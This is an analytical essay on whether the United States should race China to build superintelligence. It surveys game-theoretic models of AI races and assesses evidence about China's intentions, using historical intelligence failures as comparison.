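In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) try to refute the race-first argument using its own assumptions. They think anyone who wants to race to superintelligence has to assume that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

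If a rival knows that it will soon be at America's mercy, it has a strong reason to attack while it still can. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons it might not. If the rival doesn't realise what superintelligence means, it isn't racing, and America has no need to race either. America could try to hide its progress, but that is hard when the project needs enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity. If the rival thinks it can still win, the race is so close that America has no time to spare for safety. Spying by the rival doesn't solve the problem, because it either lets the rival keep up or fails and gives the rival more reason to use force.

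If winning the race would give a decisive advantage, loss of control also becomes more likely. An AI system could outclass every army and every other AI system only if it had improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Losing control of a system strong enough to defeat the world's armies would also be especially dangerous. Even if America kept control, winning could lead to dictatorship at home, which Rendall and colleagues also warn about.

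Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one country races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Neither side gains by breaking an agreement that the other is keeping, so they need enough checking to reassure each other.

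This argument is strong against anyone who is sure of both assumptions, but many advocates of racing are less sure. A government that moderately suspects AI will be decisive has enough reason to start competing, but it would have to be nearly certain before attacking a nuclear power. China could therefore be worried enough to race but not to go to war, a possibility that Katzke and Futerman's three exceptions leave out. The argument also doesn't apply to people who want an ordinary economic or military lead, as Katzke and Futerman acknowledge.

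The payoffs are also open to question. If American officials believe they can control superintelligence, they may prefer winning alone to mutual restraint. They would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Losing democratic checks would be a disaster for American citizens, but it would do little to deter a leader who expected to be in charge, or a government that already had few checks.

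Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which racing is rational. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction would go ahead. Katzke and Futerman reply that the two countries could avoid both risks by agreeing not to build superintelligence, so their conclusion depends on whether such an agreement is possible.

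Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument has a similar problem. They represent the race-first view by giving a country 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for being left behind. They then lower mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and racing alone to 3 because the decisive advantage may never come. With these values, a country whose rival holds back does no better by racing than by holding back too. But they chose the numbers themselves to illustrate a ranking, and the ranking depends on how much they subtract. If racing alone were worth 3.5, a country would still do better by racing, whatever its rival did. They also take no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race. They think that case is unrealistic because holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

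### The precautionary principle

Rendall and colleagues argue that governments should act on the risk of losing control even if they think it is improbable, because so much is at stake. Their argument resembles the precautionary principle in environmental law. At a United Nations summit in 1992, governments agreed in the Rio Declaration that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions of the principle reverse the burden of proof, as precautionary governance does when it requires evidence of safety before a release.

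The obvious objection is that losing to a dangerous rival could also be serious and irreversible. Nobody can prove or rule out that China would use AI to impose a permanent dictatorship, so the precautionary principle seems to require precautions against that as well. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued more generally that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option when each carries a risk of disaster.

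Supporters can reply that extinction is permanent, while a dictatorship might eventually fall. They can also point to the term "cost-effective", which makes a two-week safety test easy to justify. It does not easily justify a pause that might lose the whole lead, at least until someone has compared the two dangers.

During the Manhattan Project, scientists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, as Katzke and Futerman recount. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, he set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. No one can do such a calculation for superintelligence, so governments have to decide with rough guesses about both the danger of building it and the danger of losing to a rival.

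### A break-even sum

Rough guesses can still show what the decision depends on. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that racing cuts the chance that the rival wins by 15 percentage points, and raises the chance of a catastrophe for everyone, through war or loss of control, by 5 points. Let *R* be the harm of a rival's win and *C* the harm of a catastrophe. Racing pays if it prevents more expected harm than it adds:

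0.15 × *R* > 0.05 × *C*, which means *R* > *C* ÷ 3.

Racing is therefore worthwhile only if a rival's win is more than a third as bad as catastrophe. Someone who thinks a permanent foreign dictatorship would be half as bad as human extinction should race, but someone who thinks it would be a tenth as bad should not. A government that cares only about its own survival may see the two as equally bad, in which case it would race unless racing raised the risk of catastrophe by at least 15 percentage points.

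The answer changes if the rival is less careful, because some of its victories would have turned into catastrophes. Suppose one in five would, or 3 of the 15 points. Racing then prevents 12 points of actual rival victories and 3 points of catastrophe. The net increase in catastrophe falls from 5 points to 2, so racing is worthwhile if a rival's win is more than a sixth as bad as a catastrophe. If the rival would lose control one time in three, racing adds nothing to the overall risk of catastrophe, and it is worthwhile as long as a rival's win is bad at all.

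But the rival might be careless because it is in a race. If American racing led China to abandon precautions that it would otherwise have kept, the risk of catastrophe might rise by 10 points instead of 5. A rival's win would then have to be more than two-thirds as bad as catastrophe for racing to be worthwhile. Researchers have used formal models of rivalry to study how strong this effect is likely to be.

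| Assumption about the rival | Fall in its chance of winning | Net rise in chance of catastrophe | Racing pays if a rival's win is |
|---|---|---|---|
| As careful as the United States | 15 points | 5 points | more than 1/3 as bad as catastrophe |
| Would lose control one time in five anyway | 12 points | 2 points | more than 1/6 as bad |
| Would lose control one time in three anyway | 10 points | 0 points | bad at all |
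| Drops its precautions because America races | 15 points | 10 points | more than 2/3 as bad |

A government can use the same calculation to judge a single rule. If a testing requirement raised the rival's chance of winning by one percentage point and cut the chance of catastrophe by the same amount, it would be worth having unless a rival's win were worse than the catastrophe.

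## How rivalry changes the choice of safety in formal models

The break-even calculation came out very differently when American racing led China to drop its precautions. Nobody can measure this effect by experimenting on governments, so researchers study it with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models show which assumptions lead two sides into a race that neither wants, though the models are far too simple to predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

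### Why a leader gives up safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

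A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore the same ratio that determined the result of the break-even calculation, the harm of a rival's win divided by the harm of a disaster.

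Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, because that is the chance that its own AI works. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI works times the value the follower puts on that. The follower stays behind as long as

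*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety it can without losing, which is *s* = Δ ÷ *e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the enmity. If its lead is at least as large as the enmity, it chooses full safety.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity cuts the risk to 60 percent, and doing both cuts it to 20 percent.

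Both camps can use this formula. It expresses Aschenbrenner's idea of a lead as a safety margin, but it also implies that better relations with the rival can improve safety as much as a longer lead can. A policy that lengthens the lead may also worsen relations. If chip controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader would be no safer than before.

However, the lead in the formula is the gap in capability before safety precautions slow either team. A country can increase it with more chips or better researchers, but not by dropping safety rules, since that only lowers *s*. The formula therefore supports export controls more than deregulation.

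The world would also be safer if the leader refused to rush. If the leader, again with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, publicly committed to full safety, the follower could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.8, and the risk of disaster would be about 20 percent instead of 80. A leader with that much enmity gains nothing from this, because it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. But a leader with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5 would prefer to commit, because rushing is worth 0.2 to it and being overtaken by a fairly careful rival is worth about 0.45. The commitment only works if the rival believes it and takes more care in response.

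### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk of disaster when each team's capability is random. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. When everyone's capability is public, the formulas give a 42 percent risk. With five teams the risk is 67 percent, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival.

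Knowing more about capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, the risk is 42 percent when capabilities are public, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and zero when neither team knows even that. A leader that can see a close rival cuts its precautions, while a team that knows nothing has less reason to take risks. But public information can be safer than private information if skill matters little compared with risk-taking and enmity is low. When capabilities are private and skill matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut precautions and more competition makes a weak team less likely to win.

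Armstrong's result, if it held for states, would be a reason for the United States and China to hide their progress from each other, but his teams choose their safety level once and can't react to what they see. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the danger grows as the leading firm's capabilities get further ahead of that knowledge. A firm may hold back because its rival would notice it speeding up and respond. If capabilities stay hidden until release, a firm can build up a larger lead before the rival responds, so restraint is harder to sustain. Governments and AI companies do adjust to each other continually, so this second model is probably the better guide. Fudenberg and Koh modelled firms, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and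 China.

### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a different kind of model to examine when regulation helps. The race has many rounds, each bringing a small benefit, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. A safe player gives up some of its payoff and moves at speed 1. An unsafe player moves at a higher speed *v*, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. Players can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy the opponent's last move. They tend to switch to whichever of these strategies is earning the most.

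In a short race, the large prize matters most. If everyone is unsafe, they finish *v* times as fast but keep their gains only with probability 1 − *p*. Everyone would therefore be better off if all were safe whenever *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*. But safe behaviour spreads without regulation only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). The 3 appears because an unsafe player wins the whole prize against a safe opponent and half of it, on average, against an unsafe one, while a safe player wins half against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. Added across the two kinds of opponent, the unsafe player's winnings are three times the safe player's, before counting speed and setbacks.

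If cutting corners makes a team 50 percent faster, teams rush when the risk of a setback is below 33 percent, and they are better off doing so. Above 78 percent, they are careful without any rules. Between these two thresholds, they rush even though they would all be better off if everyone were safe, so regulation helps. Adding more teams widens this middle range.

In a long race, the small benefits along the way outweigh the distant prize, and caution spreads by itself. When the risk is low, players may be too careful, and stricter rules would make them worse off. Someone who expects an economic competition lasting decades could therefore reasonably want lighter rules than someone who expects superintelligence in two years, even if both distrust China equally.

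But these percentages don't apply to catastrophes. In the main model, an unsafe player that suffers a setback loses only its winnings. Han and colleagues found that the short-race results didn't change when the players shared the setback, but their measure of welfare still counts only the players. If a failure could also kill people who weren't in the race, caution would be better for everyone even at a risk much lower than 33 percent. The players' incentives would stay the same, so regulation would be useful over a wider range of risks.

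Governments also don't learn by copying the winners of many earlier races. In theory, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of how AI models play an AI race, the most common strategy is always to be unsafe when the maximum risk of a setback is 10 percent. At 60 percent it is to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90 percent it is to start safe and then copy. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people responded to their opponent's last move and tended to take more risks when they were behind. If governments behave like these participants, a longer American lead could make American developers more careful and Chinese ones more reckless.

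### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe is better known as a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who must cooperate to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Each side prefers caution if the other is cautious, but prefers racing if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides also prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so an agreement needs some punishment for cheating.

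*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), shows how the same race can be either game. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that builds AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other country's chance of being first falls to *x*. If at least one accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the shared risk of catastrophe.

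A country that accelerates while its rival is careful therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and pays *c*. If the gain is larger than the cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a stag hunt. For example, let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be 0.25, so that the gain is 2:

| What the countries do | Payoffs if the shared cost is 1 | Payoffs if the shared cost is 3 |
|---|---|---|
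| Both keep to the baseline | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 7 for the accelerator, 3 for the other | 5 for the accelerator, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

Whether a country should put winning before precaution depends on how much worse it is to come second, how much cutting corners improves its chance of coming first, and how much risk cutting corners creates. Race-first advocates tend to think the first two are large and the third is small. If they are right about all three, they are also right that China would be tempted to break an agreement.

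In both columns, a country whose rival accelerates does better by accelerating too. Even an enormous *c* wouldn't change this, because Abraham and colleagues assume that one racer creates the whole risk, so the careful country bears *c* whether or not it accelerates. They acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer added to the danger. In the example, a country would do better to hold back alone if its own acceleration added more than 2 to the shared cost. So the case for slowing down alone depends heavily on how much a country's own acceleration adds to the danger its rival has already created.

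*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, makes a similar argument about a complete halt. If neither side builds superintelligence, both score 0. If one side builds it, that side loses control of it with probability *q*. If *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm of losing control, building while the other side holds back is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. When *q* is above *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*), this is negative and the game is a stag hunt. That threshold is 10 percent if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if the two are equal.

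The harm of losing to the rival doesn't appear in this threshold, because nobody loses if both halt. It does appear in the RAND game, where countries that keep to the baseline still build AGI, so one of them comes second. A government that mainly fears coming second has little reason to break a halt that its rival is keeping, though it might cheat on an agreement to go more slowly. One that mainly wants the prize could be tempted to break either agreement.

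Some models produce a prisoner's dilemma by leaving disaster out of what countries care about. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each country tries to maximise its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country with that goal can only lose by pausing. This may describe a president who calls the danger a hoax, but it doesn't show that a president who believed in the danger would be trapped in the race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes make the rivalry worse. Adding an existential risk that accumulates over time creates conditions for cooperation.

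### What a lead does to the choice between racing and pausing

In Armstrong's model, teams can choose any level of safety. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, instead have each country choose between racing and pausing. They assume a country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster. When the winner takes everything, a safe win is worth 1, defeat is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −*C*.

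If the two countries are level and fairly certain what it takes to build superintelligence, the formulas give three outcomes:

- When *C* is below about 1.6, both countries race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a stag hunt.
- Above 8.9, each country pauses even if the other races.

With more uncertainty about the technology, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then does less to improve a country's chance of winning.

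Suppose one country has a lead twice as large as the ground it would lose by pausing. It pauses whatever its rival does. The rival still races unless *C* is above about 3.9, because racing raises its chance of winning from 5 to 18 percent. The overall risk of disaster is then under 3 percent, compared with 15 percent when two level countries both race. This is good evidence that a lead can serve as a safety margin, as long as the leader does pause. But the country that is behind needs a much stronger fear of disaster before it will agree to pause.

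Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, and they cite the AI safety summits and institutes that followed the expert warnings of 2023. But the beliefs that matter in the model are those of the leaders in charge, and most of this evidence predates Trump's second term.

### When a worse disaster doesn't deter

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares going first with going second and argues that once a race is under way, even the risk of a very large disaster might not make both sides stop. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side. It costs 1 to deploy, works half the time, and otherwise causes a disaster worth −20 to each side. Going first is worth 5 − 10 − 1 = −6, while going second is worth −10. Each side therefore prefers to go first, even though both would get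 0 if nobody deployed. If the disaster were worth −200 instead, going first would be worth −96 and going second −100. Going first would still be better by 4, because both sides suffer the disaster whoever causes it.

The difference grows if a country thinks it is more careful than its rival. If it expects its own AI to work 50 percent of the time and its rival's to work only 30 percent of the time, a disaster with a loss of 20 adds another 4 to the advantage of going first. A disaster with a loss of 200 adds 40. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". Both countries may believe they are the careful one, and then greater fear of disaster makes them race harder.

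But Tan's result depends on each side expecting the other to deploy. He explains that RAND's model covers the decision before a race, when both sides can still choose to cooperate, while his covers a race in progress. A country that can persuade its rival to wait has a third option worth 0, which is better than −6, and a larger disaster makes that option more attractive. Tan also suggests sharing the benefits, because neither side would gain by going first if the side that went second got half. Aschenbrenner's proposal to share the benefits with China could therefore reduce the incentive to race, but only if China believed the offer before the outcome was clear.

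Tan predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race either, because they don't shrink the prize for winning. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, since the attack on Hugging Face helped persuade Amodei to call for pacing but didn't persuade Trump.

### Restraint over time

Fudenberg and Koh found that greater danger favours restraint in their model. If the danger is low, the firms can only end up racing. If it is moderate, they may end up either racing or pacing, as in a stag hunt. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, but pacing is. This differs from Tan's result partly because the leading firm sets the level of danger, so it can make itself safer by pausing while its rival catches up.

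Firms do better by all keeping pace with safety research than by all racing when the danger of racing outweighs the growth they give up by slowing down. For example, suppose racing together would raise profits by 10 percent a year, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Keeping pace with safety then lowers their profit growth by 5 percentage points a year. They are better off pacing if racing carries the equivalent of a constant risk of disaster above about 5 percent a year. Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive, because the firms don't have to slow down as much.

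Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. The threat can keep both at the baseline if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and they earn more along the way by developing steadily than by racing. As AGI gets closer, the threat weakens because the race may end before anyone can carry it out. Cooperation would therefore be easiest to arrange while AGI still seems distant, which is also when governments feel the least need for it.

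### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a country as a single player, but American companies also race each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing companies during the period when AI takes over AI research. In the model, companies that race get through this period in 18 months. A common rule on how much computing power they use for research extends it to 69 months and reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. If only one company slows down, the risk falls much less.

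Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario and adjusted the strength of competition to fit the assumed speed, so the figures don't measure how hard the companies are racing. When he started from a 25 percent risk, competition for the prize still explained a large part of the gap between racing and the common rule. Because his model has no foreign rival, some of the haste that American companies blame on China may come from their competition with each other, and a rule binding all of them could reduce that part.

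National leaders also face rivals at home. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president's party has to win elections every few years, so it may favour short-term gains over the country's long-term interest.

Most of the models also leave out the spread of safety research. If American researchers found a reliable way to control AI and published it, Chinese developers could use it without slowing down. The time America spent on safety would then reduce the danger from both countries' systems, but it might also help China catch up by saving it the work. Gan considers a case in which companies immediately publish everything they learn about making AI more capable. No company can get ahead, so they slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies publish late and keep a lot secret, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

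Misperception can cause a race even when both governments would prefer caution. In the RAND example, suppose both governments think the shared cost is 3, but each believes the other thinks it is only 1. Each expects the other to accelerate, so each accelerates. Each gets a payoff of 3 when it could have had 6. Abraham and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the two governments see the risks the same way.

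Finally, nearly all of these models assume that safety slows development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind, and that countries may face a similar trade-off. Some rules could improve safety and also help a country compete. Better security keeps a dangerous model away from criminals and stops a rival from stealing it. Testing might prevent an accident that would turn the public against AI and stall development, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues mention. If caution made a country more likely to come first, it would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Abraham and colleagues think this is unlikely for AGI development as a whole, but it could be true of particular rules.

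## How a rival's intentions are assessed

In the formal models, two governments that both prefer caution may still race because each believes the other is racing, so a wrong belief about a rival can be enough to start a race. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears people argue that America should slow down but can't because China won't. He adds that many people in the AI industry who defend American strategy this way begin by saying they aren't China experts.

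"China is racing" can mean at least three things. Chinese companies may be trying to build AGI. The government may want the world's leading AI industry, which it has openly sought since 2017. Or China's leaders may be trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate other countries. The strongest arguments for putting the race first depend on this third claim, but much of the evidence people offer is about company ambitions or industrial policy.

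### What different kinds of evidence are worth

An assessor should ask how surprising each piece of evidence would be if the rival wanted something else. Suppose an American analyst initially sees a 20 percent chance that Beijing is racing to superintelligence (the numbers are invented). She then learns that a Chinese company has announced it is pursuing AGI. If she thinks such an announcement is 90 percent likely in a race and 60 percent likely otherwise, she should raise her estimate only to 27 percent. Suppose she learns instead that the government has secretly taken over the companies' best chips for a single training project. If she thinks such a takeover is 60 percent likely in a race and 3 percent likely otherwise, she should raise her estimate to 83 percent.

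Official speeches are usually weak evidence, because a leader can say almost anything with few consequences and is often addressing foreigners, citizens and officials at once. Statements that subordinates have to act on are better evidence, but outsiders see few of the Chinese leadership's internal instructions. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that Xi's fullest remarks on AI used to come in closed Politburo study sessions, and that the public saw only summaries.

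Military doctrine is a better guide to a rival's intentions than its public statements, since officers train and buy equipment according to doctrine. But armies also prepare for wars that their governments hope to avoid. Budgets are also harder to fake than statements, though governments hide their most sensitive spending, and money for chips could go towards either superintelligence or self-driving cars. Procurement records show what army units buy, but they can miss secret programmes, which rarely advertise for suppliers.

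Company leaders have their own reasons to announce grand goals, because such goals attract investors and researchers. Chinese companies depend on the state's goodwill, but their founders don't make state policy.

The best evidence of a rival's intentions usually comes from acts in which its government gives up something it values. For example, a state that thought a lead of a few months would decide everything would probably not let its companies publish their best models. But a government can have other motives for such acts, like winning customers abroad.

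### How past assessments went wrong

Analysts can see a rival's capabilities more easily than its intentions, so they are tempted to infer its intentions from its capabilities. In July 1955 the Soviet Union showed off its new long-range bomber over Moscow. Ten planes flew past, then reportedly circled back out of sight and returned with eight more, so that foreign guests thought they had seen 28. American analysts estimated how many bombers Soviet factories could build, assumed that Moscow would build about that many, and forecast several hundred by the end of the decade. The Soviet Union built far fewer, partly because the bomber lacked range and its leaders preferred missiles. Photographs from American spy planes eventually ended the scare over the "bomber gap".

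After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Some American estimates projected hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. The highest estimates came from the US Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, estimated much lower numbers. In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four, and America was well ahead. The Air Force's officers may have been sincere, but people tend to accept a threat more readily when it supports spending they already want.

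During the Second World War, the scientists who urged America to build an atomic bomb feared that Hitler would get one first. They had good reason, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938 and Germany still had outstanding physicists. But they assumed that German leaders would see the bomb's importance as they did. In 1942 German officials decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and they kept the research small. Allied investigators learned this in November 1944 from papers they captured in Strasbourg. Starting the Manhattan Project was a reasonable precaution, but by 1944 it no longer depended on the fear of a German bomb, and it continued after this discovery. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left it on grounds of conscience.

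Governments have also missed real threats. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history and hid much of it inside a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. American officials suspected a violation, but Western governments did not grasp the programme's scale until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, who defected later, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Like the scientists who feared a German bomb, they wrongly assumed that their rival thought as they did.

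Four famous cases aren't enough to estimate how often alarm is justified. But public statements misled people in both directions: Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force, and later Soviet leaders denied having biological weapons. Direct observation or inside information corrected these errors, and both are scarce for AI.

### Signs that China is not racing to superintelligence

China's main national plan for AI, the "AI+" initiative, focuses on using the technology. The State Council, China's cabinet, set it out in August 2025. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes it as a strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life. Its best-known targets are for how widely people use AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 2030. A government that expected superintelligence to be decisive within a few years would probably put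 its scarce chips into one enormous training effort before promoting AI in farming. However, the plan also covers automated research and engineering, so some of what it supports could help China build more capable AI.

China also hasn't imposed the secrecy and technology controls that Rendall and colleagues associate with the nuclear arms race. Its companies publish the parameters of many of their best models, and Xi endorsed open-source AI again in July 2026. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China gives a competitive reason for this openness: free models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. A country that is behind also gives away less by publishing. Publishing is therefore decent evidence that Beijing doesn't think a few months' lead is decisive today, but weaker evidence of what it would do if China were ahead.

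*The Most Dangerous Fiction* is the best-known case that the race is a fiction. In it, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues agree that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They think some people spreading the story believe it, while others may be deliberately inflating the threat. They cite ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to AGI?* (April 2025) to support their view that China is not openly racing.

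Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is a good reason to distrust confident claims about Chinese plans. American AI companies benefit from talk of a race that justifies light regulation, much as the US Air Force benefited from talk of a missile gap. But a source with an interest can still be right, so his argument mostly removes evidence for a race without adding much evidence against one. He also doesn't dismiss the danger of losing a real race. Amadori and colleagues quote him as finding it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. His paper predates much of the Chinese discussion of superintelligence, since they were already citing it in September 2025.

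More recent assessments tend to describe China as competing for a different goal. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, compares America's approach to a sprint and China's to a marathon. Channing Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, finds that Chinese industrial policy gives exceptional weight to the speed of adoption as well as of model development. Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, which the former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded to promote American technological leadership, so her employer has little reason to play down Chinese competition.

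Reassuring Chinese statements need the same scrutiny as alarming American ones. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang promised that China would not engage in "reckless international competition", as issue 19 of the newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported, but he gave up nothing by saying so. Some collections of such statements also come from people who want an agreement with China. One is *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, published in July 2026 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. The statements in it are real, but a list of promising signals leaves out the worrying ones.

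### Signs that it is, or may be

Chinese company leaders have talked much more openly about advanced AI since late 2025. That September, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference that AGI was only a starting point and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, notes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Zhipu (Z.ai) have also discussed AGI in public recently. The forum post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) says that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "a very plain idea".

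The post concludes that Chinese companies believe AGI is coming but do not yet take superintelligence as seriously. This is one observer's impression, and at least Wu seems to be an exception. A company that expects AGI to be a very useful product has less reason to rush than one that expects it to produce superintelligence soon afterwards. But if Zhipu builds a model that trains itself, the company may end up in a race to superintelligence that it did not plan. In September, Rapley thought such a breakthrough did not look imminent in China.

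Official Chinese publications have also discussed superintelligence. In January 2026, the *People's Daily* printed *Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence*, a conversation between its commentator Peng Fei and the scientist Zeng Yi. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *How to Meet the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, which discussed an "intelligence explosion". Katzke and Futerman had argued that a rival that doesn't understand what superintelligence means isn't racing. People in Washington can no longer count on China lacking that understanding. But the *Qiushi* article presents superintelligence as a danger, and Chinese officials could understand superintelligence without trying to build it.

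In May 2024 China's government also set up its third national chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about 47 billion dollars). The fund shows that China is determined to compete, but not whether it is racing to superintelligence. A state that only wanted AI in its factories would also need more chips, and American export controls give China a reason to make its own in either case.

The People's Liberation Army has written about "intelligentized" war for more than a decade, and Lee notes that intelligentization became a formal objective in the 2019 defence white paper. It means building AI into weapons, surveillance and command so that forces can find targets and make decisions faster than an enemy can. Lee finds little evidence in public doctrine that anyone in the army favours restraint. The doctrine is good evidence that China wants military advantages from AI, as the United States does. But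 an army can pursue these advantages with systems far short of superintelligence, and nothing in the doctrine as Lee describes it amounts to a plan to build superintelligence first.

The evidence fits a country whose companies increasingly want AGI and whose government supports them but cares most about adoption, self-sufficiency and political control. It fits a state-led sprint to superintelligence much less well. A secret programme remains possible, and Biopreparat, the Soviet germ weapons programme, grew very large in secret. But an AI programme on that scale would be harder to hide, because a frontier model needs enormous data centres, while germ weapons need little more than laboratories and fermenters.

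The evidence about whether China is racing helps in judging how urgently the United States needs to race, but it is much less useful for judging how bad it would be to lose. It doesn't settle what Beijing would do with a decisive advantage, since a government can show no interest in such an advantage while it seems remote and still use it ruthlessly once it is attainable.

### What China's own rules are for

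China has more binding national rules for AI than the United States, but most of them address dangers other than those of frontier AI. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Party leaders who called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI seemed for years to mean national security and sovereign control over the technology, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Carnegie found a first hint of concern about frontier AI in ethical norms that an official expert committee issued in September 2021.

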